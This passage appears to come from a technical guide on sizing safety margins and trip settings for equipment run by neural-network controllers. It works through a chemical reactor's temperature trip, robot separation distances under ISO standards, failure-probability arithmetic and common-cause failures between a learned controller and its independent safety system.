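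Nesti and colleagues combined a filter and a trip on a rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Laser distance measurements defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres a second, and one in the middle zone capped it at 1 metre a second. An obstacle in the inner zone stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. To check that the front zones were deep enough, the researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, the stop command came within 100 milliseconds.

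The side zones were deliberately smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many spurious stops. The smaller size was also justified partly by the network's output function, which could not command more than 1 metre a second. That assumption failed in another experiment, which simulated an attacker who doubled the network's output. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, with the zones limiting its speed at several points, but the argument for the side zones depended on the network, which it was supposed to leave out. A permanent cap of 1 metre a second in the safety system would have justified the same zones without any assumption about the network.

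## How large the margin must be

The trigger has to lie far enough below 200 °C to allow for the heating that occurs while the safety system responds, the error in the temperature reading, and the heating that continues after the valve has closed. The margin *M* is the sum of these:

*M* = *v*<sub>max</sub> *t*<sub>R</sub> + *E* + *C*

Here *v*<sub>max</sub> is the fastest possible rise in temperature, *t*<sub>R</sub> is the response time, *E* is the measurement error, and *C* is the later rise from stored heat. The trigger should be at 200 − *M* or lower.

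### The reactor's margin

Suppose the reactor's owner replaces the oil jacket with a compact coil and a more powerful heater. The mixture can now heat by up to 0.5 °C a second, five times as fast as before. The coil holds much less oil than the jacket, so the mixture warms by at most 5 °C after the valve closes, compared with 12 °C before.

| Contribution to the margin | Calculation | °C |
|---|---|---|
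| Rise while the sensor responds | 0.5 °C/s × 2 s | 1.00 |
| Rise while the logic unit responds | 0.5 °C/s × 0.5 s | 0.25 |
| Rise while the valve closes | 0.5 °C/s × 4 s | 2.00 |
| Measurement error | | 2.00 |
| Later rise from stored heat | | 5.00 |
| Margin | | 10.25 |

This puts the trigger at 189.75 °C, which the engineers round down to 189 °C. In the worst case the instruments read 2 °C low, so the mixture is at 191 °C when they show 189 °C. It reaches 194.25 °C by the time the valve has closed, and the stored heat then raises it to 199.25 °C.

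The same formula gives the old trigger of 185 °C for the jacketed reactor. With the same instruments and valve, its margin was 0.65 + 2 + 12 = 14.65 °C. The slower reactor needed the larger margin because its jacket stored so much heat.

The calculation assumes that oil flows at the full rate until the valve is shut. In practice the flow falls as the valve closes, so the true temperature rise is smaller. Engineers could reduce the margin by some of that difference, but they would need to test how the flow varies with valve position, and here the reduction would be at most 2 °C.

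### Where the 2 °C comes from

The temperature signal passes through three devices. Suppose the probe can be wrong by 1.5 °C in either direction, the transmitter by 1.0 °C, and the logic unit's input circuit by 0.8 °C. If all three read low by the full amount at once, the total error is 3.3 °C. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, so engineers often combine them by the root sum of squares:

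√(1.5² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = √3.89 ≈ 2.0 °C

The nuclear industry has detailed published rules for choosing between the two sums. The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes ISA-67.04.01, a standard for setting trips in nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses the 2018 edition in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), and ISA lists that edition as reaffirmed in 2025. Chemical plants are not bound by these rules, but the same statistics apply to them.

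According to NRC, the standard requires the band for each random, independent error to cover 95 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence. Because the confidence level allows for sample size, a manufacturer that has tested ten probes must quote a wider band than one that has tested a thousand with the same spread. When there are too few data to estimate the band this way, engineers must use a bounding value and document their reasons for it.

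Engineers must then combine the random errors at the same number of standard deviations. If the transmitter's 1.0 °C were one standard deviation and the other two figures were each two standard deviations, the transmitter's error would have to be doubled to 2.0 °C, and the total would rise to 2.6 °C.

Engineers may add errors directly, or combine them by another suitable statistical method, if the errors are dependent, non-random or not normally distributed. For example, if the transmitter and the input circuit share a hot cabinet and both read low when it warms up, the engineers should first add those two errors, giving 1.8 °C, and then combine this with the probe's 1.5 °C by root sum of squares, for a total of 2.3 °C. Engineers add a known one-way error in full to the root sum of squares. If the hottest liquid is always 0.7 °C warmer than the liquid at the probe, they add 0.7 °C.

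For this reactor, an engineer who doubts that the errors are independent can add them directly. The margin becomes 11.55 °C and the trigger 188 °C, which does not interrupt normal batches that stay below 170 °C. The choice matters more with many sources of error. Ten independent errors of 1 °C add up to 10 °C, but their root sum of squares is only 3.2 °C.

The 2 °C allowed for instrument error covers only 95 per cent of errors, so some will be larger. If the combined error is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 1 °C. Rounding the trigger down left 0.75 °C to spare, so the mixture would pass 200 °C only if the instruments read more than 2.75 °C low during the fastest possible rise. The probability of a reading that low is about 3 in 1,000, and the probability that it coincides with the fastest rise is smaller.

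Drift over time is harder to combine. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter whose maker specifies a drift of 0.25 per cent of its span every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. On a span of 200 °C, that is 0.5 °C every six months. Simply adding the drift for the four periods gives 2 °C, but the root sum of squares gives only 1 °C. NRC staff and outside parties have long discussed which method is appropriate. Simple addition is right if the transmitter keeps drifting in the same direction, and the root sum of squares is right if each period's drift is independent of the last. Past calibration records can show which assumption fits better, and NRC staff have generally accepted estimates based on statistical prediction.

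Overestimating an instrument's drift makes the margin larger, but it also widens the range of readings that technicians accept at the next test, so a failing transmitter may pass. A footnote in the ISA standard therefore treats larger estimates as conservative for the margin and smaller ones as conservative for the test.

The setting in the plant also has to match the calculation, because a correct margin for the reactor is useless if the technician's worksheet still lists 192 °C. The NRC reports that after nuclear operators set up formal setpoint programmes, they found conflicts between the settings in their calibration procedures and their engineering calculations.

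An older ISA recommended practice, RP67.04.02 (2000), notes a preference for evaluating instrument errors explicitly instead of including them in the overall safety analysis. For the reactor, this gives an analytical limit of 191.75 °C, which covers the heating during and after the response, and a highest permissible setting 2 °C below it. Keeping the allowance for instrument error separate from the allowance for heating makes engineers less likely to count the instrument error twice, or to remove its allowance because it looks like unneeded margin. The NRC does not endorse any version of this practice but thinks it contains useful information.

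### Process safety time

The process industries often express the margin as a process safety time. This is usually defined as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, takes this definition from IEC 61508-2.

Suppose the network opens the reactor's heating valve fully when the mixture is at a steady 160 °C. Including the few seconds the coil takes to heat up, the mixture reaches 189 °C after about 68 seconds and 200 °C after about 90. The process safety time is therefore 90 seconds, but the safety system starts to act only after 68. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, also separates the time to reach the trip point from the response time then available.

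*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts process safety time from the trip point, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. It examines a common rule of thumb that a safety instrumented function (SIF) should respond in less than half the process safety time. The reactor takes 22 seconds to go from 189 to 200 °C, so the rule gives a limit of 11 seconds.

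A system that took ten seconds to respond would satisfy this rule but could still let the reactor overheat. The mixture could rise by 5 °C during the response and another 5 °C from stored heat, and with a 2 °C error it would peak at 201 °C. The error and the stored heat take up 7 °C of the 11 °C between the trigger and the safe point. At the fastest rise, the mixture would heat through the remaining 4 °C in eight seconds, so the reactor's 6.5-second response is within the limit. Dearden also deducts a delay for trip-setting error, but an engineer using his formula here would still have to deduct ten seconds for the stored heat.

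In its *Functional Safety Podcast*, the consultancy Kenexis finds the standard definition only partly helpful for setting equipment response times and proposes the term "maximum equipment response time". That term fits the eight seconds better, because this maximum can be compared directly with the equipment's measured performance.

Dearden mainly criticises the 50 per cent rule for ignoring how quickly a particular system slows down. Deposits can make a valve stick or insulate a temperature probe. Where there is no experience to draw on, he suggests allowing for the response time to grow each year by 0.5 per cent for logic, 2 per cent for sensors and valves on clean duties, and 10 per cent of the original time for equipment prone to fouling. On a clean duty, the reactor's response time would grow from 6.5 to about 7.7 seconds in ten years, which is just acceptable. If the valve fouls, the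 total passes eight seconds after a little over three years, so the engineers would have to clean or replace the valve before then, or lower the trigger. Dearden does not expect these percentages to predict growth accurately, and he advises replacing them with test results from the plant when possible.

### Adding the rate of rise to the trigger

The 189 °C setting assumes the mixture is heating at the maximum rate. As with the old jacket, a slower rise lets the trigger move closer to 200 °C. With the new coil, the later rise in degrees is ten times the current rate in degrees per second, so at 0.1 °C a second it is 1 °C instead of 5 °C.

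The margin must allow for the heating rate to climb throughout the response, because the network could open the valve fully just as the reading reaches the trigger. The mixture would then gain 4.25 °C, including the later rise from stored heat. If the rate stayed at its current 0.1 °C a second, the mixture would gain only 1.65 °C, of which 0.65 °C would come during the 6.5-second response. A margin calculated from the current rate would be 3.65 °C. With that margin, if the valve opened fully and the instruments also read 2 °C low, the mixture would peak at 202.6 °C.

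A safe rule has to assume the fastest heating the valve allows during the response:

trip when *T* + 10*r* ≥ 200 − 3.25 − 2 = 194.75

In this rule, *T* is the reading in °C and *r* is the rate of rise in °C per second.

| Rate of rise (°C/s) | Trigger if the rate could not change (°C) | Trigger if the valve may open fully (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198.00 | 194.75 |
| 0.1 | 196.35 | 193.75 |
| 0.3 | 193.05 | 191.75 |
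| 0.5 | 189.75 | 189.75 |

Noise and lag in the calculated rate reduce the benefit further. If the logic unit compares readings ten seconds apart, noise of 0.2 °C in each can make the rate wrong by 0.04 °C a second, which causes an error of 0.4 °C in the rule. After the valve opens fully from rest, the calculated rate can also be about 0.15 °C a second too low, which adds another 1.5 °C of error. Together these errors cancel nearly 2 °C of the 5 °C that using the rate could gain for a very slow approach. Using the rate is not worth the extra complexity for this reactor, but it could be for a process that has to run at 188 °C.

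### Why the fastest rise has to come from the actuators

With a learned controller, the fastest rise is the most contentious input to the margin. Suppose that in its first year with the new coil, the network never heated the mixture faster than 0.1 °C a second. An engineer who used this figure in the formula would get a margin of 3.65 °C and a trigger at 196 °C. If the network then heated a batch at 0.5 °C a second while the instruments read 2 °C low, the mixture would peak at 206.25 °C.

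A year of records is weak evidence for a maximum heating rate, because the trip is mainly for conditions the network has not yet operated in. A retrained version might also apply more heat because faster batches score better, and people might not notice that the safety margin depended on the old behaviour. Basing the margin on the network's past behaviour would make the safety case depend on the network again.

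The engineers should therefore calculate the fastest rise from what the equipment can do. For the reactor, this means assuming a fully open valve, the pump at full speed, the oil at the highest temperature the heater can produce, the smallest permitted batch and the most reactive permitted mixture. If the network also controls the pump or the stirrer, the calculation has to include the worst combination of their settings. The NRC makes a related point about safety analyses in general, saying that they must bound both actual plant conditions and actual equipment operation to be valid.

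Setting the margin this way gives up part of the plant's operating range to allow for a heating rate that the network may never use. This matters little for a reactor that runs below 170 °C, because the reactor doesn't need to run above 189 °C. But if a new product gave the best yield at 188 °C, normal fluctuations would keep tripping a trigger at 189 °C, whereas a trigger at 196 °C would leave room for them.

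The best solution is usually to make the equipment less powerful. The engineers can halve the maximum heating rate to 0.25 °C a second by fitting a plate with a small hole in the oil line. The margin then becomes 1.6 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.1 °C, and the trigger moves up to 193 °C. Heating a batch from 20 to 160 °C at full power would take a little over nine minutes instead of a little under five, which matters little if the reaction takes hours.

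Limiting how fast the valve can open also reduces the margin needed by a trigger that uses the rate of rise. A restrictor in the air supply could make the valve take a minute to open while still letting it close in four seconds. During a 6.5-second response, the valve could then open by only 11 per cent of its travel. For a mixture warming steadily at 0.1 °C a second with the valve 20 per cent open, the margin falls from 6.25 to about 3.8 °C, provided the logic unit also measures the valve position.

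These limits have to be physical or part of the safety system, not set in the network's training or in software that the network can override. Removing the plate changes the margin, just as entering a new threshold does, so the plant needs to control both changes in the same way.

Some equipment needs full power at times, so a permanent limit would impair its performance. The safety system can instead apply the limit only near the danger, for example by halving the oil flow above 180 °C. This adds another safety function, with its own sensor and valve to maintain, but leaves the network unrestricted in the range where it usually operates.

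### The distance between a person and a robot

Machine designers use a very similar formula for the distance between a person and a moving machine. ISO (2024), in the current edition of ISO 13855, define the separation distance as the minimum distance between the point where a protective device reacts and the danger zone, such that no part of the body arrives before the dangerous movement has ended. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the main formula:

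*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*K* is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 mm a second for a reaching arm and 1,600 for a walking person. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1,600, but the result must be at least 500 mm. *T* is the total response time, including the time the machine takes to stop. A designer who measures *T* has to use the longest of ten measurements. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far a hand or other body part can reach past the device before the device reacts. *Z* covers other factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes.

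The approach speed is an agreed value based on practical experience, not a physical maximum. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling. A person running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.2 metres in a response time of 0.4 seconds, but the formula allows for only 0.64 metres. Designers should remember that this may be too little where people might run, for example near an emergency exit. The reactor's figure of 0.5 °C a second is more certain because it follows from the equipment.

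If an AI controller moves a robot arm behind a light curtain, the simplest way to allow for the arm's movement is to measure the separation distance from the limit of its reach. If space is short, the designer can measure from the arm's present position, but then has to allow for its movement towards the person. The 2024 edition has new calculations for a moving hazard, which according to Pilz use the machine's starting speed and its "potential acceleration" while the safety controls respond. The principle is the same as in the reactor, because the distance must allow for the acceleration the machine is capable of.

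Acceleration before braking can greatly increase the separation distance. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second when the person crosses the curtain. The controls take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the arm then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If its speed stays constant until it brakes, it travels 92 mm and stops after 0.27 seconds. If it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared until it brakes, it travels 205 mm and stops after 0.4 seconds. The curtain detects objects 30 mm across, so the formula in the older edition allows for a hand reaching 128 mm past it. With 40 mm added for uncertainty, the separation distance is 0.69 metres at constant speed and 1.01 metres with the acceleration.

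If the starting speed in Pilz's formula is read literally as the speed at the moment of detection, the formula gives a travel of only 85 mm for the accelerating arm. Its extra term counts the extra distance covered before braking but not the extra speed the arm carries into braking. The standard may define the terms differently, so a designer should check its full text rather than rely on the summary.

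ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The new edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes the safety requirements for collaborative applications that were previously in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. A normative (binding) annex covers the separation distance when a robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) find in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the new edition defines its functional safety requirements in more detail. That detail matters because the separation distance is valid only if the sensors and controls respond within the assumed time.

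Researchers do not always use the standard approach speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a distance for a small arm that it calls conservative. Because the workspace is small, it assumes that the person moves at 0.8 metres a second. With the paper's other values and steady braking, the distance comes to about 0.35 metres. The standard walking speed would raise this to 0.53 metres, and the speed for a reaching arm would raise it to 0.63. The lower speed is a poor basis for a safety distance because a hand can easily move faster, though it might describe how people usually moved in that experiment.

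The response time can also depend on the controller. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a two-legged robot working behind a light curtain at Siemens. Cutting the robot's power would make it fall, so it has to reach a balanced stand to stop safely. They allow 11 milliseconds for the curtain, up to 10 for the input module, 40 for the safety controller and 20 for reception on the robot, plus a radio delay and up to a second for the robot to stop.

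The researchers give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio link takes 39 milliseconds, the longest normal delay they list. But the link's watchdog timer can take up to 192 milliseconds to trigger a stop, which brings the total to 1.27 seconds. At walking speed, the difference adds about a quarter of a metre to the separation distance. The longer figure seems better to use, because the robot took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds to stand still in 12 trials where the researchers interrupted communication.

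The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. If it has one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step before stopping. Ding and colleagues therefore use the worst measured stopping time, but point out that nobody has established how often the balancing software fails. So the safety case can again depend on the controller through the response time, as it can through the fastest rise. Ding and colleagues also limit how fast the robot can approach the curtain by restricting its route and its commanded speed, which works only as long as the robot follows the command.

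### What a wide margin costs

A wider margin makes a spurious trip more likely because it moves the trigger closer to normal operation. The highest normal temperature in the reactor is 170 °C, which may read as 172 °C if the instruments are 2 °C high. That reading is still 17 °C below the trigger, so measurement error is very unlikely to cause a trip. With the same error, a batch at 187 °C would read as 189 °C and could trip the system. Measurement error reduces the usable range twice, once between the trigger and the safe point and once between normal operation and the trigger. Halving the error to 1 °C would add 2 °C of working range.

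Unrecorded allowances can also use up the range. If a process engineer, an instrument engineer and a manager each lower the trigger by 5 °C to be safe, it ends up at 174 °C, only 2 °C above the highest normal reading. Dearden warns that overly conservative specifications can cause needless design difficulties. Listing each term of the margin, as in the reactor's table, makes it easier to see which allowances have a reason.

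Output losses can be severe when people and machines share a space. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional speed limit with two methods that use measurements of the person's acceleration. The conventional rule assumes that the person is always walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. With the paper's settings, it would limit the robot to about 0.57 metres a second even if the person were standing still one metre away.

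In a simulation lasting 15,000 seconds, the robot completed 41 laps of its task under the conventional rule and 994 under one of the new methods. The conventional robot had to stay on its path and wait, while the faster one could swerve around the person, straying a long way from its path, so the 24-fold difference cannot be attributed to predicting the person's movement alone. The second new method limits how far the robot may stray, and it cut the average path error by 63 per cent compared with the first.

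The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot stops. A sudden lunge breaks that assumption, just as a valve opening suddenly breaks the assumption of a constant heating rate. Parma and colleagues rely on a minimum distance of 0.25 metres to absorb the error, and they update the prediction 500 times a second. Their results show how restrictive it can be to assume a worst-case speed, but a safety case would still need an upper bound on how far a person can move before the robot has stopped.

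A warning zone can reduce the number of stops without shrinking the margin. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at its normal speed when both are clear, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. The method also records where people go in the cell, uses these records to propose new zones, and compares the new zones with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space. The records are a good guide to where a warning field will cause needless slowing, but a weaker basis for setting the protective distance, since the next person may take a route nobody has taken.

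Frequent trips also encourage people to bypass the system. An operator who loses a good batch every week may be tempted to wire around the temperature contact, which leaves the reactor with no margin. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on overriding protective devices and on muting, a temporary automatic suspension, so the standard allows for some legitimate interruptions. The plant should treat a request to bypass a trip as a reason to check whether the margin is wider than necessary. Frequent trips also affect how reliable the safety system has to be.

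The shutdown can cause harm as well. Ding and colleagues warn that stopping their robot too abruptly can make it fall. Suppose one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall and an overly large protective zone causes 20 unnecessary stops a day. Those unnecessary stops would cause about one fall every 50 working days. A gentler stop would reduce the falls, but it takes longer and so requires a larger separation distance, which may cause more stops.

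Designers should therefore try to shorten the response, improve the sensor or reduce the stored energy before accepting a wide margin. In the reactor, a valve that closes in two seconds instead of four reduces the margin by 1 °C, and a coil that stores half as much heat reduces it by 2.5 °C. If normal operation still comes too close to the trigger after these changes, the plant should run at a lower temperature, because raising the trigger would remove an allowance the calculation shows is necessary.

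## How reliable and how independent the safety system must be

A correct margin protects the reactor only if the heating valve closes when the reading reaches 189 °C. How rarely the valve may fail to close depends partly on the AI controller, because a controller that overheats more batches gives the safety system more chances to fail. The argument for leaving the controller unassured has five premises:

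1. Every dangerous excursion shows in the measured quantities before the safe point.
2. From the trigger boundary, the shutdown action can still bring the equipment to a safe state.
3. The safety system rarely fails to act.
4. Whatever makes the controller go wrong does not also disable the safety system.
5. The controller does not cause more demands than the engineers allowed for.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the choice of measurements, safe state and margin. Premises 3 to 5 are about how often things happen, and engineers can test them with arithmetic.

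### The permitted failure probability

Suppose the reactor's owner tolerates one burst from overheating in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. With the old conventional controller, the safety system had to act about once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. It may therefore fail on at most 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of demands, which is one in 500. IEC 61508 sorts such figures into its four safety integrity levels:

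| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |

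The reactor needs a SIL 2 function, but some SIL 2 functions are not reliable enough. The least reliable fail on almost one demand in 100, which would give this reactor about 0.005 bursts a year, five times what the owner tolerates.

Most of the failure probability comes from faults that nobody notices until the next test. Suppose the reactor's chain from probe to valve develops a hidden dangerous fault 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years, and technicians test it every year. A fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chain is out of action for 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 of the time. Testing every two years would double that figure to 0.004. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that the integrity of a system with few automatic self-checks depends critically on the interval between tests.

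### Ten demands a year

Suppose the network causes 10 demands a year. Multiplying 10 by 0.002 gives 0.02 bursts a year, which is an overestimate. The chain develops a hidden fault only 0.004 times a year on average, and each fault can cause at most one burst, because the burst reveals it. The average is therefore at most 0.004 bursts a year.

A fault that appears with time *s* left before the next test causes a burst if at least one demand arrives in that time. If demands arrive at random, the probability of this is 1 − e<sup>−*Ds*</sup>. Averaging over all the times at which the fault could appear gives the rate of bursts:

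*H* = *λ* [1 − (1 − e<sup>−*Dτ*</sup>) / (*Dτ*)]

Here *λ* is the rate of hidden dangerous faults, *D* is the number of demands a year and *τ* is the time between tests in years. When demands are rare, *H* is close to *λDτ*/2, which is the number of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. *H* levels off at *λ* as demands become frequent. IEC 61508 therefore switches to dangerous failures per hour for functions that have to act often. HSE puts the boundary at one demand a year.

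A margin that is too small can cause a burst even when every component works. Suppose the engineers overlooked a combination of conditions that occurs in one demand in 10,000 and takes the mixture past 200 °C. The number of bursts from this cause is the number of demands divided by 10,000.

| Demands a year | Bursts a year from hidden hardware faults | Bursts a year from the margin |
|---|---|---|
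| 0.5 | 0.00085 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.0036 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.01 |

At 10 demands a year, hardware faults alone cause 3.6 times as many bursts as the owner tolerates. Monthly tests would reduce the rate to about 0.0013 bursts a year, because technicians would find many faults before the next demand. Without them, the chain's rate of hidden faults has to fall from 4.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> an hour to 1.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.001 a year. Both rates are in the SIL 2 band, so an engineer who checked only the SIL rating would miss the problem.

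Better hardware does not correct an error in the margin. At 10 demands a year, the margin error alone causes bursts at the full tolerable rate, and at 100 it causes more bursts than the hardware does. The figure of one in 10,000 is also valid only if the network causes the same mixture of demands as the old controller, which may nearly always have approached the trigger slowly. If the network usually opens the valve fully at 180 °C, the fastest rise becomes the most common, and a margin that is wrong only for the fastest rise fails on most demands. This is another reason to calculate the margin from the equipment's limits.

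### What engineers may claim for the network

An engineer might try to keep the demand rate low on paper by claiming that the network almost never overheats a batch. IEC 61508-1 limits this claim. IEC's summary of the rule, reproduced in Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To ...*, gives four conditions for leaving a control system outside the safety-related category:

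- The safety analysis allows for more than 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures an hour from the control system.
- The engineers adequately demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate they allow for.
- They determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate from, and independent of, all safety-related systems.

HSE gives the same figure, and adds that a control system is itself safety-related if someone claims a lower rate for it to show that the risk is tolerable. A rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour is about 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or one every 11 years. The reactor's engineers would have to assume at least that many demands on the trip, even if the network seemed perfect. The trip would then need a failure probability of about 0.011 or less, which is at the strict end of SIL 1, so it is needed however well the network performs.

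Demonstrating the claimed failure rate is harder for a neural network than for an ordinary controller, because there is no table of failure rates to consult. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, consider relying on operating experience. They say this would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, which are hard to accumulate in practice. The usual rule is that *T* hours without a failure support a claim of 3/*T* failures an hour with 95 per cent confidence, so their SIL 1 figure corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 band. A claim of 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour would need 300,000 hours, which is still 34 years on one reactor.

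A claim of 10 dangerous excursions a year is much easier to support, because it requires less than four months of operation without one. Engineers who want to leave the network unassured should therefore claim a high rate of dangerous excursions and install a better safety system. They should also review the claim after each retraining, because the earlier operating hours were recorded with a different network.

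Nobody can list everything that might go wrong inside the network, but engineers can list the ways its output could be wrong, because that output is one number between 0 and 100. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology, lists the prompts that engineers use in hazard analysis, such as "too much", "too late" and "opposite". Applying these to the valve command gives a short list: too far open, open too long, closed too late, or moving the wrong way. A network that also ran the pump and the stirrer would need a longer list, covering combinations.

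The engineers can also limit the number of demands instead of predicting it. The logic unit could count trips and, after the second in a year, disconnect the network until someone has found the cause. Two demands a year would still require better hardware than the present chain, but the margin error would then cause only 0.0002 bursts a year. The counter would add little complexity, since a person already has to reset each trip.

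### Causes that both systems share

Multiplying the number of demands by the failure probability assumes that a demand is no more likely when the safety system is broken than at any other time. But a common cause can create the demand and disable the safety system together. Every such event leads to a burst, so its full rate is added to the total. A common cause that occurred once in 100 years would add 0.01 bursts a year, ten times what the owner tolerates, however reliable the safety system was otherwise.

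The reactor's heating valve is a common cause of failure because the network and the safety system both use it. Suppose half of the 0.004 hidden faults a year are the valve sticking wide open. The network then cannot reduce the heating, so the batch overheats and the spring cannot stop it. These faults alone would cause 0.002 bursts a year, twice the tolerable rate, even if the network were flawless. The calculation so far underestimated this risk because it treated a stuck valve as harmless unless an unrelated demand arrived before the next test. The remedy is a second valve in the oil line, with its own spring and solenoid, that the network never moves. Technicians have to test this valve regularly because it stays open for months at a time.

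A shared temperature sensor poses a similar danger. If the network and the logic unit relied on the same probe and it read 20 °C low, both would read 175 °C when the mixture was at 195 °C, and the network would go on heating it. Separate probes are better, and probes of different types are better still, since deposits or a bad calibration may affect two identical ones in the same way. The processing of readings can also be a shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, attribute a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm, with no diverse back-up, for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings.

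Loss of power simply closes the reactor's valve, but it is much more serious where the safe state needs something to keep running. HSE says that protective measures such as emergency cooling depend heavily on utilities, and that every utility the protective system needs is part of that system. If a power cut stops both the main cooling pump and the emergency pump, the emergency pump provides no protection.

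AI controllers tend to need more data connections than thermostats, because developers collect the controllers' records for retraining and load new versions. If operators want the logic unit's readings on the same screens, a fault or an intruder on the plant network could reach the logic unit too. A wired contact or a one-way link can send those readings out without letting anything in.

Software updates are risky if the controller and the safety system share an update tool or a supplier's package. For example, a technician could load a file with the wrong temperature scale into both the controller and the logic unit. Updating them at different times with separate tools, and testing the trip after each update, makes this much less likely. The logic unit should rarely need an update, even though developers may retrain the network every month.

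People and calculations can be common causes too. HSE includes maintenance procedures and personnel among the things that systems may share. A shared simulator is less visible. Suppose the developers trained the network in a computer model of the reactor, and the safety engineers used the same model to calculate the margin. If the model underestimates the heat from a reaction, the network overheats the mixture and the margin is too small for the same batch. Separate probes and valves do not correct this error, so the safety engineers should base the worst case on their own measurements of the mixture.

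Part 5 of IEC 61508 illustrates how the control system and the safety system can fail from a common cause. The method in Part 6 (IEC, 2010) quantifies only hardware-related common-cause failures. For a learned controller, this leaves out failures caused by a simulator or update tool that both systems share, which may be more important than the hardware failures.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

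Suppose the reactor had two different shutdown channels and each failed on one demand in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby explain why experiments do not support multiplying these probabilities to conclude that both would fail together on only one demand in a million. Some demands are harder than others for any design, so if one channel fails, the demand was more likely to be hard and the other channel is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the rest. Each channel still fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as one in a million.

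Their solution uses a different fact about the second channel. Channel A is complex, and engineers claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail in a way that matters for safety. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is not perfect. Then

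probability that both fail on a random demand ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and does not change between demands. Once *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known, learning that A has failed on a particular demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The product is an upper bound on the probability that the system fails, because an imperfect B still handles many demands correctly.

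The idea came from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. If an assessor had put the probability of a design fault in the secondary system at 1 in 100, the upper bound on the probability of both systems failing would have been 1 in 100,000.

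Assessors do not know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about the channels may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that both designs rest on the same mistaken hazard analysis, in which case both would certainly fail, and otherwise accepts the two figures above. The probability of failure is then about 0.01, almost entirely because of the possible shared mistake. Littlewood and Rushby derive a conservative bound that needs only three estimates from the assessor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to update the estimate after a number of demands without failure.

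The result does not apply directly to an AI controller and its trip. Both of Littlewood and Rushby's channels respond to demands, and either can bring the plant to a safe state, whereas the reactor's network causes demands. Treating the network as channel A would mean claiming that it usually prevents overheating, and the engineers wanted to avoid making that safety claim. Without it, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and the bound is *p*<sub>B</sub>.

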